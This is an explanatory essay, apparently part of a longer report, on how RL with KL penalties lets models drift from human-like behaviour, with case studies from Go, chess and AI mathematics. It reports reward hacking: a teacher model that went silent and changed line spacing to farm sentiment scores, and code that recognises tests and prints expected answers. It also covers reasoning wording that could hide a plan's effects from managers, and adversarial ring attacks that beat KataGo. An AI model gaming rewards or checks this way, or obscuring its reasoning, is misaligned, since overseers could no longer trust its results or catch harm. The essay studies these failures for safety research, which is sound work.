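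Gao and colleagues make the same point in general terms, noting that some changes raise KL without affecting reward, and that very small, targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. Plans built from familiar steps add especially little. In the earlier five-step task, raising the success rate on each step from 10% to 90% turned near-certain failure into frequent success, and that change can add as little as 8.8 nats in total. A plan written in an invented language would add far more, even if it recommended only extra evening clinics.

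Changing the moral details of a plan can require even less KL divergence. If the starting model is equally likely to write a version of the hospital plan that protects patients with insecure jobs and one that sends them to the back of the queue, RL can make it always write the harmful version with a KL divergence of 0.69 nats.

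## Where the KL limit fails or is not applied

A KL penalty keeps a trained model close to its starting model, so it only protects against behaviour that the starting model makes very unlikely. The starting model learned by imitating people, but it may still give a small probability to things those people would never do. RL can then make that probability large. Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideally careful imitator has this problem.

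The KL limit fails partly because KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Suppose hospital planners never delete patients from the waiting list to make it look shorter, but a model trained to imitate them does so 1% of the time. The divergence of the planners from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, and imitation training keeps this divergence small. If an RL-trained model also deletes patients 1% of the time, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the planners is infinite because it sometimes does something they never do.

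### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

The argument concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that might describe the planners' behaviour. A program L bits long starts with a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs start with more. Programs that predict the planners' decisions well then gain weight. The imitator's probability for an action is the weighted average of the programs' probabilities. This is a version of Solomonoff induction, a method that no computer can carry out in full.

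Any program that predicts the planners well can be modified by adding an instruction to do whatever earns the most reward once the waiting list passes 4,000 names. If the list has never passed 4,000, the original and modified programs have made identical predictions about everything the planners did, so past data can't favour one over the other. The modified program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, so it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Every program the imitator considers has a modified version like this, so when the list does pass 4,000, the imitator gives the reward-seeking policy at least 2^(−Δ) of its total weight.

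An RL agent can adopt that policy. No course of action is more than 2^Δ times as likely under the agent as under the imitator, so the KL divergence is at most Δ bits, or about 0.69 × Δ nats. If the extra instruction takes 100 bits, the divergence is at most about 69 nats. A limit of 0.01 nats per token would allow that much over 6,900 tokens. The agent can also imitate the planners exactly until the list reaches 4,000, which adds no divergence and leaves the whole allowance for afterwards.

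According to the theorem, after an unprecedented event, some policy gets arbitrarily close to the maximum reward while staying within a fixed KL divergence of the imitator. The bound depends on how many bits it takes to describe the reward, the event, and a number that combines the target reward with the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, plus a small constant for the code that searches through possible actions. It does not depend on the amount of training data.

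More data helps a little, because it leaves fewer simple events that have never occurred. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. A clock reaching a large round number, for example, is a new event that is easy to describe. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting road conditions missing from enormous datasets.

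The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. The theorem also requires an input shift, although a new date would be enough. The bound matters only if the description is short compared with the KL budget. A reward that reaches the agent as a number takes few bits to describe, but a reward model with billions of parameters could take a great many.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

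The researchers tested whether anything similar happens in practice by having a language model play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, wrote the student's lines and served as the reference for the KL limit. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward between 0 (negative) and 1 (positive). Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

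The researchers first tried a standard per-token KL penalty but could not find a weight that worked. When the weight was low, the penalty no longer restrained the agent once it found a high-scoring strategy, and when the weight was high, the agent never learned anything. They therefore built a hard limit into the model, set at a total of 10 or 20 nats per episode.

With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Because an empty exchange uses very few tokens, the teacher could collect many of these scores in one episode. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more in. A limit of 10 nats didn't allow all of these changes, but the teacher used nearly all 10 nats to move towards silence.

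Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. After several empty replies, the base model itself is likely to produce another, so continuing the pattern adds almost no KL. When the researchers doubled the episode length without raising the total KL limit, silence was about as frequent as before with a limit of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The average KL per token had roughly halved, so a low average is weak evidence that behaviour has stayed normal.

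GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the teacher with less freedom to depart from the base model:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat teacher | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat teacher | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat teacher | 10-nat teacher, 82.3% | 10-nat teacher, 85.7% |

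A policy that always does something the base model does once in 22,000 conversations has a KL divergence of 10 nats from the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. If they are right, the agent moved further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them, as the theory predicts.

This is fairly good evidence that RL can exploit simple behaviour with little KL divergence from the base model, but weaker evidence for the theorem. Nothing unprecedented happened in these conversations, and a base model's tendency to continue patterns explains much of the result. The researchers say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure and that their theory concerns an unrealistic learner. They also point out that silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded, whereas the theory claims that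 reward-seeking behaviour is simple *because* it seeks reward. The sample was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little.

### Asking for help instead of guessing

They propose fixing this by changing the starting model. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that keeps a shortlist of plausible models of the person it imitates. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model on the shortlist assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the person what to do.

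Suppose two models of the hospital's planners are still plausible:

| Action | First model | Second model | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add evening clinics | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Double-book slots | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Delete names from the list | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Ask a planner | – | – | 20% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator that found the two models equally plausible would delete names 10% of the time, and RL could raise that figure. The cautious imitator never deletes names, so a policy with a finite KL divergence from it can't either. If the true description of the planners is on the shortlist, the cautious imitator never gives any action a higher probability than the planners do. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the planners. The shortlist can be made long enough for this to hold with any desired probability below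 1.

The requests for help become rarer over time. In a toy simulation from the 2022 paper, the imitator took over restaurant recommendations for a travel agency whose three clients would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. It started with about half a million possible models of the agent it was replacing. Over 20 runs, no client left, and the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, or about 4% of the times a client needed a recommendation.

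Nobody knows how to build this imitator at the scale of a language model. An ensemble of several models might approximate the shortlist, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since the ensemble could miss a plausible model. The method also limits capability. If even one plausible model of the planners gives the overbooking scheme zero probability, the cautious imitator does too, and the hospital gets the scheme only if a planner suggests it. The researchers expect "decently-superhuman performance" at best. A developer who wants plans that no person would have thought of may find the method too limiting.

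### Rewards with rare, enormous errors

A KL limit can also fail when the starting model imitates people perfectly, if the reward occasionally contains a huge error. The main result from Kwa and colleagues, described in the previous section, is that heavy-tailed errors allow a very high average reward with almost no KL divergence and no real improvement.

Suppose the chance that an answer's score is too high by more than t points is 1/t². Errors above 10,000 points then occur once in 100 million answers. If RL makes them occur once in 1,000 answers, the KL divergence is only about 0.01 nats, but the average score rises by about 20 points because these errors average 20,000 points each. RL could produce the same rise with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015 nats by making errors above a million points occur once in 100,000 answers. The other 99,999 answers would be the same quality as before.

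This trick doesn't work when the error is light-tailed, because the chance of an enormous error falls too quickly for its size to make up for its rarity. It also doesn't work when the reward has a fixed maximum. A test suite that returns only 0 or 1 can still be wrong, but by no more than 1 point. Limiting the range has a drawback when the stakes are extreme. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

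The result doesn't mean training will find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think the KL divergence is more likely to grow during training than to shrink towards zero, and they are more worried about a fixed cap on it. Once the average score is very high, a model under such a cap may gain more by making its rare errors bigger than by keeping its ordinary answers good.

Heavy tails probably don't explain the fall in true reward that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured, since the open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails. More likely, the reward model's errors are related to quality, as when it scores padded answers too highly. The KL penalty therefore can't be the only reason training on human preferences has worked as well as it has.

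### Training without the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models used KL regularisation, but that is no longer a safe assumption. *DAPO* (2025), an RL recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits the penalty. It argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of thought will move far from its starting point anyway. The recipe also scores answers by checking them against known solutions instead of using a learned reward model, whose mistakes the penalty was meant to contain. It raised a 32-billion-parameter base model's score on the 2024 AIME from near 0% to 50%.

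By the end of 2025, removing the penalty was common practice, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, which saw no over-optimisation or instability as a result. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject and that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, reports dropping the penalty because the two GPUs used for training didn't have enough memory for both the reference model and the model being trained.

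Developers who keep the penalty often make it weak. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as an example of a common value of β in RL with verifiable rewards. *Euston* (2026), which trains a model to judge whether mathematical statements are true, uses 0.001. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ceiling on KL from the previous section is 25 nats when β is 0.04 and 1,000 nats when β is 0.001. These figures are rough because common methods rescale the rewards, but 25 nats is enough to raise the probability of an event from one in 70 billion to 1.

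Some developers use the penalty for another purpose, to keep the model trying different answers long enough to learn from them. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), a model learned to write database queries. Without a penalty, the entropy of its token choices (a measure of their variety) fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 training steps, and its accuracy stopped improving early. The developers prevented this with a penalty of 0.005, which they cut to 0.001 after 40 steps. They removed it after 80 steps, which left the model free to move away from the starting model.

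The penalty remains standard when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Even then, the reference model may change during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) finds that periodically replacing the reference with the current model works better than a fixed penalty or one that weakens over time. If training reached the exact optimum before each replacement, ten rounds would allow as much departure from the original model as dividing the penalty coefficient β by ten.

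Training recipes without a KL penalty usually still limit individual updates. In *DAPO*, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability above 1.28 times what it was when the model generated the current batch. This slows the change, but the model can still move far from its starting point over many batches. For example, a token's probability could rise from 1% to 90% in 19 batches.

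Most of this evidence comes from developers who publish their methods. *DAPO* reports that OpenAI withheld key details of how it trained o1, its first reasoning model. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether developers limit how far training moves the strongest commercial models from their starting points, or how strict any such limit is.

### Staying close without being told to

With β at zero, the training objective "makes no reference to the base model" (*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). RL may still stay fairly close to the base model, because it learns from answers the model already produces. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared RL without a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate answers from elsewhere. They taught a 3-billion-parameter language model mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and taught a robot model to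 pick up a can.

At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL-trained models had moved less from their starting point and forgotten less. The KL divergence on the new task explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. Training only on the model's own correct answers had much the same effect as full RL, so the important factor seems to be learning from the model's own attempts.

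Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, under simplifying conditions, that RL with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the policy closest to the starting model among all those that always pass. This limits how far the model moves, but the closest such policy can still be far away if the starting model rarely succeeds. This may be why *DAPO* describes large departures while *RL's Razor* describes small ones. The *DAPO* recipe took a base model from almost no success to 50% on hard problems, and *RL's Razor* compared RL with a method that moved models further than RL did.

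The closest policy may also not be the one developers want. Suppose a model solves a programming task honestly in 1% of attempts, and in another 3% it cheats by writing code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. The closest policy that always passes the tests keeps these proportions, so it cheats 75% of the time, at a divergence of 3.2 nats from the base model. A policy that always solves the task honestly is further away, at 4.6 nats. Staying near the base model favours whichever way of passing was already more common. Shenfeld and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized models, and they say it is unknown whether the pattern holds for the largest ones.

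### Changes in the language of reasoning

The departure is visible in how models write when they reason. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues that replaced one token in 25, the base model began 16 answers to a problem in 15.6 different ways on average. After RL it used only 3.2 openings, nearly always some version of "Alright, I have this problem". It also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, up from 0.3.

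Those phrases are ordinary English, but in some reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3, which Apollo Research and OpenAI published in 2025, words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" recur where they have no obvious meaning. *DAPO* also reports gibberish and repeated words in its model's longest answers. A reward that checks only the final answer doesn't discourage such output, and without a KL penalty nothing pulls the wording back towards human text. This is a plausible explanation for o3's traces too, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about its training to confirm it.

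Odd wording makes a plan harder to check, though it doesn't make the plan harmful. If the hospital's model started using "vantage" to mean patients it expected to give up waiting, a manager could read all of its reasoning without noticing what the plan would do to those patients.

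## Superhuman play in Go and chess

Board games are the clearest case of a program taking new actions toward a fixed goal. It can play moves unlike anything people play, but the same rules still determine who wins.

### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A group of stones comes off the board if the opponent fills every empty point next to it.

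Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised the commentators, almost all of whom said that no human would play it. AlphaGo's model of human play gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game, and AlphaGo won the match 4–1. People sometimes play moves this improbable too. Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won.

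AlphaGo used two neural networks. The policy network suggests moves and the value network predicts the winner, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. The system first learned from thousands of expert games, then improved by playing against versions of itself. During a match, it also looked ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one trial at a time. In each position, the search follows the move with the highest value of

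Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result of the trials that began with that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, n is the number of those trials, N is the number of trials for all moves together, and c is a constant. AlphaGo then plays the move with the most trials.

Suppose there are only two moves, with P = 0.9999 and P = 0.0001, and Q is the same for both until the search tries the rare one. The search will try the familiar move about 10,000 times before it tries the rare move once. If the rare move then looks clearly better, the search spends nearly all further trials on it, and after roughly 10,000 more, AlphaGo chooses it. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* explains that move 37 must have had a very high estimated value to overcome its low probability. That estimate came partly from the value network and partly from fast simulated games played to the end.

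The same formula may explain why AlphaGo handled move 78 badly. The search runs few trials on a reply to which the policy network assigns a very low probability, so it can easily miss a good one.

### Learning from its own games

Later versions learned without human games. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself (self-play). *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that it won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had defeated the world number one, Ke Jie, 3–0. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185, while no human has exceeded 3,900. That gap implies that the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

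*Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes how AlphaZero, which also plays chess, alternates between two phases. It first plays games against itself from the starting position, using search to choose its moves. It then trains its policy to predict what the search chose and its value estimate to predict who won. If the search finds a strange move that works, the policy gives that move a higher probability next time, and the positions that follow from it enter the training data.

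AlphaZero's training has no KL penalty or similar constraint to keep it close to human play. A strategy that is off-distribution for humans may therefore be one that AlphaZero has used in thousands of training games.

Self-play can also lead to familiar ideas. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's internal representations, although it had never seen a human game.

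### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They represented a concept as a vector v, a direction in the network's internal activity. For a given chess position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a worse line that its search had rejected. They then looked for the simplest v (the one with the smallest sum of absolute values) that satisfies

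v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activity after t steps of the preferred and rejected lines. Such a vector may represent something that the preferred line has more of, such as active pieces.

The researchers kept a vector only if they could teach the concept it represented to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero using example positions. This removed 97.6% of the vectors. They also removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors because AlphaZero's games did not account for them better than human games did.

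They also compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from grandmasters' games. As inputs, the two sets were about equally varied, spanning 728 and 730 independent dimensions. In a late layer of the network, AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 dimensions and the human positions 7,857. This suggests that similar inputs can involve different ideas, but the network was trained on AlphaZero's games, so it may simply represent those in more detail.

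Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 afterwards. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. All four players received the teaching, so the improvement may have come from getting used to looking for counterintuitive moves rather than from learning the concepts, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge.

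In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by its opponent, then retreated to the same square. The pawn move weakened the opposing king, which let AlphaZero give up its queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would lose the game. Provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens are both old ideas, but the combination surprised the grandmaster, much as with the hospital plan.

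The teaching didn't always work. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a concept that involved giving up material for space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the teaching, but rejected its move in a similar puzzle afterwards because the opponent could try to hold on to the extra material.

### Human Go after AlphaGo

Human professionals have also changed how they play. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare each of 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021 with the best alternative. Decision quality had changed little for 66 years, then rose markedly after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs.

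They also identified the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in their data. After 2016, these novel moves came earlier in the game. Novel moves had previously scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's quality index, but the gap shrank to 0.09 points as novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

A move copied from a program counts as novel here if no professional had played it before, so some of the novel moves came from programs. But memorisation can't easily explain all of the improvement, because quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's top choice, and between moves 21 and 50, when nearly every game has reached a position never seen before.

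In the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player, interprets the same data as showing a minimal effect on human performance. The strongest evidence that AI caused the improvement is a natural experiment summarised in *Computers and chess masters*. Players doing military service in Korea, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers did.

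Some changes in professional Go began before AlphaGo. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured a game's complexity by how strongly the contested areas of the board depend on one another. Professionals began to sustain more of this complexity after 2008, when weaker search programs were already appearing, and it peaked between 2016 and 2019.

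Programs can still surprise the people who study them most. In July 2026, the world number one, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start. Shin trains with AI for more than ten hours a day, and 37.5% of his moves match its recommendations, compared with an average of 28.5%, according to the *Yangcheng Evening News* (羊城晚报, 2026). He lost the first game and said an unexpected move at the very start had made all his preparation useless. He won the next two, Kwon (권, 2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo*.

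### Beating KataGo with a weak player

Self-play makes a program familiar with its own strategies, but not with every position that an opponent can create. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an attacker by playing it repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though it loses to human amateurs.

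The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start.

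In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where this attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness.

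| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more of this training | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more of this training | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, newer attacks added to training | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
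| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The defences made attacks harder. For example, the new attacker that won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096. But none of the defences withstood attackers trained to beat them.

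These failures came from input shift, not from a strange strategy that KataGo had invented. Its opponent steered the game into unusual positions, which KataGo then misjudged. Self-play may seldom explore such positions, since the system plays against an equally strong copy that evaluates positions in the same way. Tseng and colleagues consider this a likely cause, because changing the network's design didn't help.

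Self-play can also teach a program to misjudge positions it does reach. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) counts training positions in which the player to move would lose against perfect play but wins because the opponent makes a mistake. The value network then learns to rate these positions as good.

The shift can be small by human standards. The defended programs had trained on many rings but still lost to rings of a different size or with different stones inside, which people find just as easy to defend against. Training on examples therefore didn't teach KataGo the general idea, which a beginner can learn from a short explanation.

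### What carries over from games

In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, treats move 37 as a sign that AI was ready to tackle real scientific problems. Move 37 also supports an optimistic view of safety. AlphaGo's goal didn't change when it found a move that people almost never play. Self-play later took its successors much further from human play, and their only goal was still to win. If new actions don't in themselves change a system's goal, an AI's unprecedented plan for a hospital need not be more worrying than a familiar one.

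The reply is that Go has three features that open-ended tasks lack: winning is exactly defined, nothing outside the board affects the result, and AlphaGo didn't have to learn a human value such as fairness from examples that might not cover a new plan. The hospital manager, by contrast, wants a shorter waiting list but wouldn't accept every way of getting one, and patients can respond to the plan in ways that no fixed rules cover.

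Even in Go, who wins can depend on the exact scoring rules. An earlier attack by Wang and colleagues beat KataGo 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass while a few of the attacker's doomed stones were still inside KataGo's territory, and the attacker then ended the game. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones before counting. The computer rules that KataGo trained under leave them on the board, so KataGo lost territory that most people would have counted as its own.

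The ring attacks are a more serious problem for the optimistic view. The rules fixed KataGo's goal, but KataGo chose its moves using a learned estimate of its chance of winning, and that estimate was badly wrong in unfamiliar positions. A system with a perfectly defined goal can therefore still misjudge whether it is achieving that goal. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve outside games.

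KataGo's opponent was trained specifically to find its weaknesses. Hospital patients aren't trying to do this to an AI, but RL can find a reward model's errors in much the same way. In Go, the final score at least reveals the mistake, whereas a shorter hospital waiting list wouldn't show that patients had given up on their operations.

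## New results in mathematics and research by language models

A mathematical proof is valid or invalid regardless of opinion, so mathematics has as exact a standard of success as Go. But it has no list of legal moves, so a model has to generate its own approaches. The first discoveries by language models came from systems that made mathematics more like a game by using a program to score every attempt.

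Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) used a language model to write short programs. The system ran each program, scored its output, and put the best programs into the next prompt as examples to improve on. It was applied to the cap set problem, which involves finding large collections of points with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous record. Its successor AlphaEvolve (2025), which edits longer programs, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, observes that such systems work best when the objective is a number a program can compute, and that they search a narrow space that people have fixed in advance.

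General-purpose models then began to answer research questions directly. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved several statements from the long list of problems that Paul Erdős posed. Some of these results were already known outside that list. Problem 397, for example, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### The unit distance conjecture

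A language model first solved a famous open problem in May 2026. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n, staying below n^(1 + ε) for any fixed ε above zero once n is large enough. He later offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in a single attempt, and Alon and colleagues checked and simplified the argument.

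The best arrangement Erdős could find was a square grid. Since 1105 = 4² + 33² = 9² + 32² = 12² + 31² = 23² + 24², a point deep inside a large grid has 32 others at distance √1105, counting every sign and order of the two steps. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √1105 makes all these distances equal to 1. The number 1105 is 5 × 13 × 17, and each further prime of the same type (one more than a multiple of 4) doubles the count. But the primes get larger, so the grid has to grow too, and the number of unit distances is only about

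n^(1 + c / log log n)

where c is a constant. The extra exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, just as the conjecture requires.

The new construction treats the grid as a number system. A grid point (a, b) stands for the complex number a + bi, and in this system 5 is not prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). The number 1105 factors into three such pairs. Picking one factor from each pair gives 8 products, and rotating each product by quarter-turns gives the 32 points. A number field is a system of this kind that may contain further numbers, such as √5. Its degree is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one member, which is 2 for the numbers a + bi.

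Erdős kept the field fixed and used more and more primes. The model kept the primes fixed and used fields of higher and higher degree. In suitable fields, a prime such as 101 breaks into a number of pairs proportional to the degree, so the number of choices grows exponentially. If f is half the degree, the construction has about Aᶠ points, and each has about Bᶠ others at distance 1, where A and B stay the same as f grows. Counting each pair from both ends, the number of unit distances is about

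Aᶠ × Bᶠ = n^(1 + ln B / ln A)

If B is greater than 1, the extra exponent is positive and no longer shrinks. The points start in a space with far more than two dimensions, so the last step projects them onto a plane. In the chosen fields, a number with size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them, so the projection preserves the unit distances.

The hard part is keeping B above 1. As the degree rises, the members of a field usually become sparser and factorisation fails in more ways, and both effects reduce the gain. Golod and Shafarevich had already found infinite sequences of fields in which these effects grow slowly enough. Any fixed exponent above 1 refutes the conjecture. With the sample values that Alon and colleagues give, the extra exponent is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so n must have about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the extra factor reaches 2.

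Most of these ingredients were already in the literature. Mathematicians had counted the numbers of size 1 in fixed fields, and coding theorists had used the infinite sequences of fields. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had proved a stronger fact about how primes split in such sequences than the one the model used, so part of the model's argument was more subtle than it needed to be. The step that produces many numbers of size 1 resembles an argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. The new idea was to let the degree of the fields grow without limit in this problem about points in a plane.

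### Why mathematicians missed it

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, had put this one on a list of the top ten a month earlier. He thinks people missed the construction because it needed a good mathematician to meet four conditions at once:

1. They had to spend a lot of time on the unit distance conjecture in the first place.
2. They had to try seriously to disprove it, although Erdős had often said he believed it.
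3. They had to expect enough from other number fields to spend a long time exploring them.
4. They had to know class field theory, the relevant branch of number theory, well enough to see that existing results would finish the job.

If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet all four.

Will Sawin says the third condition was so demanding because Erdős's method gives exactly the same bound in any other fixed field. Nothing suggests that the choice of field matters or that a sequence of fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using number fields and thought of increasing their degree, but he describes this as "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

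The model had less trouble with the second condition. Arul Shankar, who read its chain of thought, found that the model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample. The model ran quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics and became methodical only when it reached the right one.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group of experts like the paper's nine authors would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the model's solution. They had no reason to look. On this view, people were unlikely to find the proof because of how they spend their time, not because any single step was beyond them. The strongest models may not have been very unlikely to find it. Days later, Liu reports, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof.

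Timothy Gowers, whose measure is the number of hints an expert would need, at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering if mathematicians would soon be finished. He was relieved to learn it was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, while a proof seemed to need a major new idea. He still bet that AI would soon solve many problems whose solutions would be harder to explain away.

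### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 families of problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta Magazine* account summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so most attempts presumably failed. Within days OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others. Liu reports that OSVerify, a checking system Liu helped build, found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked in each of 11 OpenAI preprints.

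One result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version in Lean. A unique game is a set of constraints that each link two unknowns, so that knowing one fixes the other. For example, x might have to be three hours later than y on a clock. If all the constraints can hold at once, a solution is easy to find, because one can guess a single unknown and follow the constraints from there. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns games where some constraints must fail. It implies that, if the clock has enough hours, it is NP-hard to tell a game in which 99% of the constraints can hold together from one in which only 1% can. A fast way to tell them apart would therefore give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. It also follows that doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard for many practical optimisation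 problems.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who spent years on the conjecture, judged the proof's construction to be completely new, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, agrees and identifies the main device, an encoding that computes each visible value from a much larger hidden space. If the encoding is honest, random noise in the hidden space rarely changes the value, but every sufficiently rich family of linear functions detects the noise. This connects the new construction to older work by letting the proof apply an existing theorem unchanged.

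Xie surveyed 38 of the 372 families. An AI system read the argument for each family, usually picked out up to three devices, and looked for earlier versions of them in the literature. It then gave one of four grades:

- "New" means that it found no precedent for the device, even if the parts are classical.
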